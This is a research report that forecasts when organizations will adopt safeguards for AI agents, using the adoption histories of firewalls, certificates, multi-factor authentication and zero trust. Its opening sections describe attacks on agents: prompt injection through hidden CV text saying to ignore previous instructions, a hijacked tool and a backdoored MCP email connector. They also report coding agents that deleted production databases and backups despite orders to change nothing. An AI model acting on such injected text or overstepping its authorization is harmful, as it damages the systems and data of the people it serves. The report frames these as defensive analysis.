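# How quickly past security changes were adopted, and what that suggests about safeguards for AI agents

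## What is being forecast, and why past security changes are used

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Organizations use agents for tasks such as writing software, handling customer requests and managing purchasing. Because agents can take actions, they can also do damage, so engineers and governments have proposed safeguards, which are technical or organizational measures that limit what an agent can be made to do or can do by mistake. These safeguards still have to come into general use, as older computer security measures once did. Firewalls, public key infrastructure, multi-factor authentication and zero trust each took years to spread after people had recognized the threat. Their histories are the evidence used here to forecast how quickly safeguards for agents will be adopted.

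This report forecasts when more than half of the organizations that run AI agents will have working safeguards. Organizations without agents are excluded because they have nothing to guard. A policy that nobody enforces does not count as a working safeguard. The forecast does not cover when agents will be safe, because attackers can still get through a defence that nearly every organization uses. On current safeguards, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

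### Why tools create a security problem

A language model by itself only produces text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. NIST asked only about systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. The same boundary suits this forecast because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a database, but an agent with write access may change the database before anyone checks.

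An AI agent gains permissions with each tool it is given, and these add up. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's full privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. In this pattern, which security engineers call a confused deputy, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them.

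### Outsiders who mislead the agent, and agents that overstep unprompted

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nothing inside the model marks one part as a command and the other as data. Developers can make the attack harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions or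 by labelling the outside text as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent it.

In the recruiter's case, the harm is a bad shortlist. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the stakes change once the model holds credentials, and lists leaked data and unauthorized changes among the results. According to *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, whether an attack succeeds depends on how the agent interprets the hostile text and what controls its surroundings enforce. Safeguards can work at either point, but David C would put most of the effort into the surroundings, with fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do no matter how badly it has been fooled.

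An outsider can also attack an agent through its tools. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the history of internet security with the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools. The AI company Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and it now covers more than 170,000 tools. One case in the paper is an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark. Its publisher built up trust over 15 versions, then added a backdoor that sent blind copies of emails to an external server. Sometimes an attacker needs no malicious code, because agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that they pick persuasively described tools more often.

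The other kind of threat involves no attacker. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit ran destructive commands against a live system during an explicit freeze on code and actions. The founder using the agent said it had deleted the company's production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a similar case at PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder said a coding agent erased the production database and the backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the company's cloud provider.

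*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent overeager when it takes actions the user never authorized on a harmless task that it could have finished without them. Users rarely list everything that is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. In one example, three of four widely used coding agents destroyed an old settings file that they should have left alone. Ordinary pressures seem to be enough to cause such behaviour. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses 44 real cases and earlier research to identify 14 kinds of trigger, only two of them malicious. That ratio is weak evidence of how often each threat occurs, because the collection focused on users and agents with no bad intent.

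Surveys do not establish the frequency either. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA, but an agent can go out of scope because someone hijacked it or because it misjudged its task. The distinction matters for the forecast because the remedies only partly overlap. A filter for hidden instructions in incoming email would not have helped PocketOS, while a credential that cannot delete backups protects them whether the agent was hijacked or made a mistake.

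### Judging a case from its details or from similar cases

One way to estimate when safeguards for AI agents will be in general use is to study the details of the agent case, including the products on sale, the rules under discussion, and how long each remaining step should take. Another is to look at how long comparable changes took in the past. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called these the internal and external approaches to prediction, now usually known as the inside view and the outside view. They argued that people, including experts, rely on the details of the case in front of them even when they have little information about it, and neglect what happened in similar cases.

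Plans usually set completion dates too early, an error known as the planning fallacy. This is partly a matter of probability. A building is finished on time only if deliveries arrive, workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people are bad at judging this intuitively. Adding a safety margin rarely fixes the estimate, because the padded figure stays too close to the original guess.

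In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes learning this from his own project. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years. Fox's own written guess had been around two years, although he already knew about the other teams.

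Kahneman calls the near-perfect match a fluke, and one anecdote could not validate a method anyway. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen set of cases, shows roughly where the answer lies. Such a set is called a reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within it. The base rate should include the 40% of teams that never finished as well as the seven to ten years the others took, because a forecast that leaves out the failures describes only the teams that succeeded.

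Several past security changes show how many years can pass between recognizing a threat and widely adopting a defence. This interval can serve as a reference class for AI agents, even though their security has no real precedent. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a similar approach in 1977. They accepted that some problems are essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000, and offered a partial remedy: predict a different quantity. For example, the costs of developing two unrelated technologies may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which each ran over budget compare quite well.

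Choosing how broad a reference class to use requires judgment. To forecast sales of a new novel, Kahneman and Tversky considered all hardcover novels, which provide plenty of data but differ too much from one another, and books by the same author, which are more alike but may be too few to show the full range of sales. A class of all new information technologies would also be too varied. Completed security changes for AI agents would be the ideal class, but there are almost none. Past security changes inside organizations fall somewhere between these two classes.

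After that comes the question of how far to move from the base rate when the details of the case point elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky tied the answer to predictability. If impressions of a case have told forecasters nothing about outcomes in the past, the best guess is the class average; if impressions have been a perfect guide, the forecaster can follow them all the way. The simplest rule that satisfies both conditions is

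estimate = class average + r × (impression − class average)

where r runs from 0 for no predictability to 1 for perfect predictability. For the spread of a security measure r is probably low, since adoption depends on budgets, laws and rival priorities that are hard to see from the technology itself. That is a reason to begin with the histories and adjust later.

The method has a respectable record of use, but that is weaker evidence for it than a record of accurate forecasts would be. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that by 2005 the American Planning Association was encouraging planners to use reference classes for non-routine projects, alongside their traditional methods.

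### The four defences

A firewall sits between an organization's network and the outside, and allows or blocks each connection according to rules the organization sets. It protects against strangers on the internet who try to reach machines that aren't meant to accept outside connections.

Public key infrastructure is the system of digital certificates that lets a browser check that a website belongs to, say, a particular bank, and then encrypt the traffic. Without it, anyone between the browser and the site can read or alter the traffic, or impersonate the bank.

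Multi-factor authentication requires a user to give a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, so someone who steals or guesses the password cannot log in with it alone.

Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that the system checks identity and permission for each request, even when the user or device is already inside the network. It guards against an intruder who has got past the outer defences and moves from one machine to the next.

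These four are natural comparisons because organizations had to change how they worked to adopt them. Someone had to decide which connections the firewall should allow and keep the rules current as the business changed. Websites had to obtain and install certificates, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as costly and notoriously difficult for much of the web's history. Multi-factor authentication changed every employee's daily routine, and zero trust requires an organization to work out who needs access to what. Patching requires much less, because the vendor corrects the code and the customer only has to install the update.

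SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a website's database through a form field, is closer to the patch end of the scale. David C dates the first descriptions to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010, after which better defaults made them rare. Developers could prevent the attacks with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating a visitor's input as a command. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so organizations must manage the risk through design, permissions and monitoring, which are slower to adopt.

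The new safeguards also derive directly from the old defences. NIST notes that some organizations already protect agents with zero trust designs and with least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, summarized a survey of more than 300 security professionals. The most common way of securing AI was with general-purpose tools and processes that the organization already had, and products made specifically for AI security came last. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered NIST's request that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

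The comparison is weaker for agents that overstep unprompted. Firewalls, certificates and multi-factor authentication guard against outsiders, but an agent that wipes a database usually has valid credentials and is working for a legitimate user. Zero trust is the closest match because it also limits insiders, but its checks still allow harmful actions that are within the agent's permissions. For both kinds of threat, the comparison is also limited because, as Bucknall and colleagues observe, the technology for encrypting web traffic worked long before most sites used it, while many weaknesses of agents have no robust technical solution yet.

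The four cases were also chosen because they are well known, which may bias the result towards defences that eventually caught on. *The outside view* cites research on private equity investments in which a proper reference class produced better forecasts than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker, and four famous defences are much like those analogies. Less famous defences have fared worse. For example, DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic proof to the internet's directory of domain names, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

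## Choosing the start date, the end date and the measure

How slow DNSSEC's adoption looks depends on the start date and on whose adoption is measured. Engineers finished its current standard in 2005, but they already knew that attackers could forge answers from the internet's directory, so counting from when the threat was known gives a longer lag. A figure of "below 10%" is also unclear unless it specifies whether it covers the domain owners who sign their records or the servers that check the signatures. The same choices arise for every defence, and a forecaster who makes them after seeing the histories can arrive at almost any lag.

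### Four dates

| Date | What it marks | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Practitioners publicly accept that the threat is real | The first year in which people other than the discoverers respond in public, for example with an official warning or a new standard |
| Availability | An ordinary organization can buy or install a defence that works | The first year of a product or free tool that needs no research staff; patents and prototypes do not count |
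| Majority | Half of a stated population has the defence in use | The first reading of 50% or more that later readings do not reverse |
| Saturation | Nine tenths of that population has it in use | The same rule, at 90% |

By default, the adoption lag runs from recognition to majority adoption. It includes the time engineers need to build a working defence and the time organizations then need to adopt it, and the availability date separates the two. The distinction matters here because, as Bucknall and colleagues pointed out, many of AI agents' weaknesses still have no robust technical solution. We can't learn how long building a defence takes from cases where one existed from the start.

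The date when a majority adopted a defence depends on which population is counted. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs every year, asked about two-factor authentication, the most common form of multi-factor authentication. In late 2025, 90% of large businesses required it for at least some networks or applications, compared with 47% of all businesses. It had therefore reached saturation among large businesses but not yet a majority of all businesses, so for all businesses only the minimum lag is known. The figure for all businesses mostly reflects very small ones, because firms with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of British businesses, excluding sole traders.

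Adoption can also go backwards, so one reading above half is not enough. DSIT tracks the share of businesses that report controls in all five areas a government scheme treats as basic, including firewalls and malware protection. That share fell from 29% in 2020/2021 to 21% in 2024/2025, then rose to 24% a year later. Where two readings fall on either side of half, a straight line between them gives a rough date for when adoption crossed it.

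### When to start counting

In *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, Elovici and Rokach (2014) timed the early part of the lag by counting documents. They chose five kinds of threat: phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other private data), SQL injection, botnets (groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control), distributed denial of service (flooding a target from many machines at once) and advanced persistent threats (long, well-funded intrusions, often by governments). They collected 146,282 records of articles, scientific papers and patents from eleven databases, covering 1990 to 2012, and had 72,221 after removing duplicates. For each threat, they noted the year of the first report, first scientific paper and first patent application.

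Scientists usually published within a year of the first report of a new kind of threat, and never took more than two. Elovici and Rokach report that industry was slower, with the first patent application coming one to six years after the first report. They assumed that a product would take at least another year, and concluded that organizations go about two to three years without an effective product against a new kind of threat.

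Their own dates imply a longer wait. The gap between first report and first patent was two years for advanced persistent threats and for denial of service, five for botnets, six for SQL injection and 17 for phishing. Adding a year for a product to follow the patent gives three years in the two fastest cases and six in the median case, botnets.

The 17-year gap for phishing also depends on a doubtful start date. Elovici and Rokach's text dates phishing to 1996, when the word appeared in a hacker newsgroup, but their results table uses a 1987 conference paper. Counting from 1996 cuts the gap to eight years. They date SQL injection to 1996 in the text and 1998 in the table, so that gap is eight or six years. The median of the five gaps is five years with either set of dates, but the mean is 6.4 years with the table's dates and 5.0 with the text's. With so few cases, the median is the safer summary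 because one wrong date can't change it much.

Dating a threat by its name can also put its start too late. The searches depended on distinctive names, but Elovici and Rokach accept that a threat can exist long before anyone names it. They say that attackers were mounting advanced persistent threats before the US Air Force coined the term around 2006, so part of the short gap may come from a late start date. The recognition date therefore depends on what practitioners did about a threat, whatever they called it.

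The end of their interval is weaker still, because a company can patent a defence and never ship it, and a defence can spread without a patent. Elovici and Rokach say that proper design of a web application easily prevents SQL injection, so the first patent, in 2004, is poor evidence of when a defence became available. They also say that SQL injection was still among the most common attacks on web applications when they wrote. Their study supports a rough guess that several years can pass between recognition and availability, but it provides no evidence about the majority date.

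### What to count

HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, relies on public key infrastructure certificates. Felt, Barnes and colleagues worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, which gave them unusually good data from two major browsers for *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017). They still found no single number that captured adoption.

One of their examples involves two people, Alice and Bob, who search for cats on Google and read the same nine results. Google encrypts its page, but the nine other sites do not. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so her browser loads Google once and the results nine times, and 10% of her page loads are encrypted. Bob opens each result in the same window and goes back to Google before the next one, so his browser loads Google nine times and 50% of his page loads are encrypted. Only Bob has reached the halfway mark by this measure, although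 an eavesdropper could read the same nine pages in both cases.

Counting time removes the effect of tabs, and Chrome can record how long each page stays in view. Counting requests adds a distortion, because loading one page may take hundreds of them. If someone spends equal time on an unencrypted page that makes one request and an encrypted page that makes nine, 90% of their requests are encrypted. Counting bytes gives more weight to large files such as video. Felt and colleagues cite 2014 measurements at a home internet provider, where HTTPS made up 44.3% of connections but only 13.8% of downloaded data.

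The choice of measure can affect whether a change appears to have reached majority adoption. In one week of early 2017, HTTPS accounted for 36% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in Japan by a strict count, and 55% by a looser count that included moves within a page, such as clicking on a friend's name on Facebook.

Counting websites gives a different adoption rate from counting visits because a few sites receive a large share of the visits. In February 2017, 87% of the 100 most popular sites on Alexa, a traffic-ranking service, supported HTTPS, compared with 40% of the sites on Alexa's list of about a million and 10% of the 101 million servers in an internet-wide scan. The top 100 were also an unusual sample because Google owned 20 of them.

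Adoption figures also depend on whether they include cases where the defence is impractical. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84% of page visits in Chrome on Linux used HTTPS, or nearly 97% when private sites such as company intranets were excluded. Private sites have trouble getting trusted certificates because many networks reuse the same names and addresses, so an issuer has no single owner to verify. Either figure is defensible, provided the forecaster uses the same way of counting throughout.

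Felt and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the decision. A browser maker should count page loads if it worries about annoying users, and sites if it worries about extra work for web developers. The forecast for agents is about organizations, so it should count each organization that runs agents once, whatever its size. Counting agent actions would better measure total exposure, but a few large companies could push the share of actions covered by safeguards past half while most organizations had none.

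### Surveys, telemetry and scans

Surveys can cover things outsiders can't observe, such as a company's internal rules, and a random sample can represent a whole country. DSIT's survey is a good one, in which interviewers call each firm at least seven times unless they get an answer or a refusal sooner. Results for all 2,112 businesses that took part have a margin of error of at most 2.6 percentage points. But those businesses were only 7% of the firms in the sample used, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible records, and the margin of error doesn't account for any difference between them and the firms that didn't take part.

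DSIT also warns that firms may give answers that flatter them. It rules out comparisons with the government's 2012 to 2015 surveys because their respondents were self-selected and skewed towards large businesses. A history that joined the two series could show a rise or fall caused entirely by the change in method.

*Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people overstate their speed in installing software updates. The study showed 2,092 survey respondents real update messages and compared their answers with records of 517,932 updates on home computers. People said they would update within a week, but most of the computers took a few weeks. The true gap is probably wider, because the study included only computers that eventually installed one of the updates. It covered only home users, but if organizations exaggerate in the same direction, survey-based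 dates for majority adoption will tend to be too early.

Telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, but its coverage is limited. Only 0.7% of people using the standard version of Firefox had opted in when Felt and colleagues collected their data, and people who opt in may differ from everyone else. Each company also sees data only from its own product and decides what to publish.

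Surveys and telemetry can produce very different adoption figures for the same defence. Dark Reading's *Security Fears & Remote Work Drive Continued 2FA Adoption* covers a 2021 survey of American and British adults by Duo Labs, part of Cisco, which sells two-factor authentication. In that survey, 79% had used two-factor authentication at least once, up from 28% in 2017, and 72% used it regularly. A straight line between the two surveys passes 50% in late 2018. But according to X's *Account Security*, only 2.6% of active accounts on the service, then called Twitter, had two-factor authentication switched on in the second half of 2021.

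Both figures can be right because the survey counted people, while X counted accounts on a service where two-factor authentication was optional. Someone who enters a code for their bank every week counts as a regular user in the survey, even if they don't need one for any other account. Fewer than a third of the respondents used two-factor authentication for all their applications.

Scans probe systems from outside, so they need nobody's cooperation and other researchers can repeat them. They suit defences that face the internet, such as website certificates, but work less well for anything behind an organization's boundary. *Guardians of DNS Integrity* (2024) examined which resolvers, the servers that look up domain names for users, check DNSSEC signatures. Open resolvers answer queries from anyone, so the researchers could study the queries these resolvers send when they look up a signed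 test domain. Closed resolvers don't answer queries from outsiders, so the researchers had to infer their behaviour by comparing their queries with the patterns from the open ones. A scan like this would not show whether employees need a code to reach the payroll system, or which files a company's AI agent may delete.

### From owning a defence to being protected by it

An organization can have a defence but leave it off, turn it on for only a few systems, or turn it on everywhere and still be open to attack. Published figures often mix these cases.

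The measured adoption of web encryption depends on whether we count sites that support it or sites that use it by default. In 2017, 87% of Alexa's top 100 sites could serve encrypted pages, but only 23% sent visitors to them by default. Part of that gap was a technicality, since Google's sites failed the test for default encryption because of how they redirected visitors.

Partial coverage can make a defence look more common than it is. Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024) reports that 63% of organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. If partial implementation counts, most organizations had already adopted zero trust, but the strategy typically covered half or less of an organization's environment. DSIT's question about firewalls is stricter because it specifies the entire IT network, and 74% of businesses still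 said yes.

Some defences are turned on but provide no protection. *An End-to-End View of DNSSEC Ecosystem Management* (2017) found that only 12% of the resolvers that request DNSSEC records try to validate them. The other 88% would accept a forged answer. Even a working defence can leave significant gaps. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted page visit, so someone whose browsing is 95% encrypted is still at risk.

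Independent testing is the best evidence that an organization is protected, but few organizations have been tested. In DSIT's survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five basic areas, but only 5% said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, the government scheme that certifies those controls, and 2% to the version with an external technical assessment. Some firms probably meet the standard without seeking a certificate, so 2% is too low an estimate of how many are protected. The 24% is probably too high, because firms reported their own controls.

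For the majority and saturation dates, "in use" means switched on and enforced. Few sources have tracked coverage or protection long enough to show when either reached those levels, so the lag to real protection will usually be longer than the lags measured from the histories.

### A checklist for adoption figures

- Who is in the population, and does a company of five people count as much as one of 50,000?
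- What does it take to count as an adopter: owning the defence, switching it on, covering every system with it, or passing a test?
- Did the researchers ask people, collect records from software or probe from outside, and whom did that method miss?
- Does whoever published the figure sell the defence?
- Is there an earlier figure from the same method? Without one, it is hard to say when adoption passed half.
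- Is the margin of error smaller than the distance from 50% or 90%? DSIT's 90% for large businesses comes from only 155 firms, too few to tell it from 87%.

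## Firewalls, 1988 to 2004

Large organizations took a little over seven years from recognizing that strangers could attack them over the internet to the point where most of them had firewalls. Home users waited almost sixteen years for a version of Windows that switched its firewall on by default. The first figure depends on a few small or unrepresentative surveys. The second measures the time until a default setting changed, because there are no good counts of protected home computers.

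### The worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988, a self-spreading program now known as the Morris worm infected computers at Berkeley, Stanford, NASA and elsewhere. Avolio describes it in *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years* as the moment the people who built the internet realized it was no longer a closed community of trusted colleagues. They began to share information on preventing further attacks, and new mailing lists about security appeared. This public response makes 1988 the recognition date.

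Some specialists had seen the problem earlier. *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), by Steven Bellovin of Bell Labs, covers attacks that work even if every program is written correctly. For example, many computers granted trust based on the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. In *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, Bellovin recalls that the paper was nearly finished when the worm struck. He was motivated partly by an accident in which a new workstation, plugged into the wrong network, took over the router's address. He reasoned that an attacker could do the same on purpose.

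One defence in his paper was a gateway that rejects outside traffic labelled as coming from inside, which is now a standard firewall rule. Bellovin had already been using the word "firewall" in emails for several years. Counting from those emails would lengthen the lag, but they gave other organizations nothing to act on, so the worm is a better starting point. Even after publication, Bellovin says, one of the attacks in his paper received little attention until the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it against the researcher Tsutomu Shimomura several years later.

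Bell Labs also had a working firewall before almost anyone else. Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, reports that a sweep of 1,300 internal Bell Labs machines around the time of the worm found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. The worm never reached them, because the internet gateway ran neither of the two programs the worm exploited. Bell Labs was also lucky that the machines at the other end of a second, unguarded connection shut down before the worm could cross it. The gateway doesn't count towards the availability date, because Bell Labs researchers built it themselves, modifying the core of its operating system.

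### From filtering routers to a graphical product

In 1990, Cheswick wrote that most institutions preferred convenience to security and connected to the internet through a simple router, which let strangers reach every internal machine. *LAN Security* (1991) describes most corporate and academic networks the same way. Over the next few years, four developments made it easier to protect such networks.

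The cheapest kind of firewall was a router with filtering rules. A filtering router reads the label on each packet of data, which includes the addresses of the sender and recipient, and forwards or drops the packet according to the rules. Cheswick wrote in April 1990 that Cisco's routers could already do this, so many organizations could start with equipment they owned. Writing the rules was harder. Avolio says that administrators had trouble identifying every part of an application they needed to restrict, and had to change the rules when people moved around. Cheswick also complained that the router kept no log of attempted break-ins.

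On 13 June 1991, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) delivered to a chemical company what was probably the first commercial firewall of a more elaborate type. It combined filtering with proxies, which are programs that make connections on the user's behalf so that inside and outside computers never communicate directly. A proxy can also allow some actions and block others, for instance by letting employees fetch files from outside but not send files out. Customers no longer had to design such a firewall themselves, and two competing products soon followed.

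On 1 October 1993, the security company Trusted Information Systems (TIS) released the source code of its firewall toolkit for free. Ranum and Avolio (1994) explain in *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* that they kept the parts small so that others could check them. The toolkit's program for receiving mail had about 700 lines of code, compared with 20,000 in sendmail, the standard mail program and one of the two programs the worm had exploited. But a firewall still needed an experienced Unix administrator. Ranum and Avolio considered making the toolkit install itself, and decided against it because people without the necessary skills might then install it and be unable to tell whether their network was secure.

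Check Point introduced Firewall-1 in 1994. It let administrators set rules with icons and a mouse, while earlier firewalls required them to edit text files. Avolio says this greatly simplified installation and administration.

The best availability date is 1991, when an organization could first buy a complete firewall from a vendor. The date could arguably be 1990, because filtering routers were already on sale and, according to Business Communications Review (1994), were still the most common type of firewall in January 1994. It could also be 1994 if an "ordinary organization" is one without a Unix expert. The choice changes how much of the lag is attributed to building the defence and how much to adopting it, but the total lag stays the same.

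Official advice on firewalls came after the products. In December 1994, six years after the worm, the NIST guide *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* recommended that organizations strongly consider a firewall before connecting to the internet (Wack and Carnahan, 1994).

### When half of large organizations had one

In 1994, the computer scientist Mike Schwartz told the New York Times that a 1992 survey had estimated that 35% of internet computers were behind firewalls. His remarks are in a database kept by Elon University. We can't infer from this how many organizations had firewalls, because one company with thousands of computers behind a single gateway could account for much of the total.

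The best evidence for the majority date is a survey by the consultancy CSC of 286 senior IT managers, mainly at large American corporations. Trapp (1996) reported in *Inside business* on 11 February 1996 that 52% of their companies used firewalls. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the true figure could have been below half. But adoption was rising fast, and a later survey found 81% in 1998. If the true figure in early 1996 was 46%, linear growth to 81% two years later would still have passed 50% by the middle of 1996. The two surveys used different methods, so this is only a rough check.

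A much smaller study, *A Preliminary Study of Industry's Use of the Internet* (Mawhinney and Larsen, 1996), gives a similar result. It is based on 35 replies to questionnaires sent to 147 people in the Denver area. Of the 24 organizations that used the internet, 12 had firewalls. With so few replies, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and almost a quarter of the replies came from software developers. The study is more useful for showing how much the result depends on which organizations are counted. Half of those that used the internet had a firewall, but only 34% of all those that replied did. The forecast for AI agents uses the narrower kind of population.

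The rapid growth in the number of companies online also complicates the seven-year figure. Mawhinney and Larsen cite a 1995 estimate that more than 1,500 companies were joining the internet every month. A company that connected in 1995 and bought a firewall the same week had no delay, even though firewalls took seven years to reach a majority of large organizations. The seven years therefore measure how long the threat was known before most large organizations had firewalls, not how long a typical company was exposed. The same distinction will apply to AI agents, because many of the organizations that will run them have not started yet.

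Some of the firewalls in these surveys may not have been protecting anything. Cobbsblog's *Firewalls 1996 to 2008* (2008) recalls that in 1996 IT professionals from big companies were still asking what a firewall was, and that several people at a firewall conference that year had bought one but weren't sure where to put it. A stricter definition of "in use" would push the majority date later, perhaps into 1997, but there is no good way to measure how much later.

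### The CSI/FBI surveys

From 1996, the Computer Security Institute (CSI), a membership organization for security professionals, ran an annual survey with the FBI's San Francisco office. The *CSI/FBI 2000 Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2000) reports that 81% of respondents used firewalls in 1998, 91% in 1999 and 78% in 2000. The 2001 figure was 95%, according to Schneier's *IT Must Be More Vigilant About Security, Survey Shows* (2001).

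These figures are weak evidence about ordinary businesses. Only 13% to 15% of the people who received the questionnaire in 1998, 1999 and 2000 returned it. In 2000, 30% of respondents worked for organizations with at least 10,000 employees, and only 12% for organizations with fewer than 100. CSI sent the questionnaire to information security professionals, so a company without one had little chance of being included. The survey's editor called it "non-scientific" in InformIT's *Been Down So Long It Looks Like Up To Me*.

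The dip in 2000 helps show how far the series can be trusted. Route Fifty (2000) noted it at the time and called the trends a little confusing. Reported firewall use fell 13 points, but two random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about four. It is hard to believe that so many organizations removed their firewalls and put them back within a year. More likely, different organizations answered, since most people ignored the questionnaire and the replies were anonymous.

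But if less careful organizations had answered in 2000, the reported use of other defences should have fallen too. Instead, antivirus use rose from 98% to 100%, and Datamation reported that the use of intrusion detection rose from 42% to 50%. CSI may have changed the question, or someone may have made a mistake. Whatever the cause, a change of 10 or 15 points between two years of this survey is weak evidence of a real change.

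An error of that size wouldn't change the majority date, because even 78% is far above half. The saturation date is much less certain. The 1999 figure doesn't count because the next one fell below 90%, so saturation came in 2001, about 12 years after the worm. The Tolly Group, a technology testing company, found a similar level in December 2002, when 96% of 52 network architects, mostly at sites with more than 1,000 users, said they used firewalls.

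Firewall adoption remains incomplete among smaller businesses. Thirty-seven years after the worm, DSIT put it at 74% for all British businesses.

### Home computers and the Windows default

Microsoft included a firewall in Windows XP in 2001, but left it off unless a setup wizard or the user turned it on. In August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. The worm could infect an unpatched computer that accepted its connection, without the user doing anything.

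Bekker, in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*, reported within days that Microsoft would ship new copies of Windows XP with the firewall on. Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, said the original setting was "probably the right decision" in 2001 but that times had changed. Russ Cooper, a security expert and frequent critic of the company, said Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of an existing product.

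The change reached existing users through Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, an advisory dated 30 August 2004, says the firewall was now on in almost all configurations. According to Microsoft, the update also closed a gap during startup, when computers had previously been on the network briefly before the firewall began to work.

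Leaving the firewall off had avoided compatibility problems. Microsoft warned companies that the new default could interfere with file and printer sharing, instant messaging and the tools that IT departments use to manage computers remotely. It recommended testing important applications before installing the update. Companies still had a reason to accept the disruption, because an employee's laptop could pick up a worm on a home network and then infect other computers at work from behind the company's main firewall.

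The lag for home computers depends heavily on the start date. Service Pack 2 came one year after Blaster, almost three years after Windows XP and almost sixteen years after the Morris worm. Blaster is too late a start, because Microsoft must have recognized the threat before it built a firewall in 2001. But few homes were online in 1988, so the sixteen years include a long period when most households had little to protect. The end date is also uncertain, because people still had to install the update or buy a new computer to get the new default. Most home computers may not have had a firewall on until somewhat later than August 2004.

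| Population | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large organizations | Morris worm, November 1988 | DEC's firewall, June 1991 | 2.6 |
| Large organizations | DEC's firewall, June 1991 | Half have firewalls, February 1996 | 4.7 |
| Large organizations | Morris worm, November 1988 | Half have firewalls, February 1996 | 7.3 |
| Large organizations | Morris worm, November 1988 | Nine tenths have firewalls, early 2001 | about 12 |
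| Home computers | Morris worm, November 1988 | Windows default, August 2004 | 15.8 |
| Home computers | Windows XP, late 2001 | Windows default, August 2004 | 2.8 |

The decimals come from the calendar dates and are more precise than the evidence. For large organizations, any lag from seven to nine years would fit the surveys, since adoption had clearly passed half by 1998.

### What firewalls did not stop

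In the 2001 CSI/FBI survey, 95% of respondents had firewalls and 64% reported unauthorized use of their systems. About as many incidents came from insiders as from outsiders, so the second figure doesn't measure how often firewalls failed. But 40% said that hackers had penetrated their systems from outside. Schneier thought the true number of compromised companies was much higher, and blamed companies for buying security products without hiring experts to run them or monitoring their networks. Professional Security reported that the CBI, a British business group, had warned in a 2001 survey that firewalls could give false comfort unless organizations configured them to fit their risks and kept them up to date.

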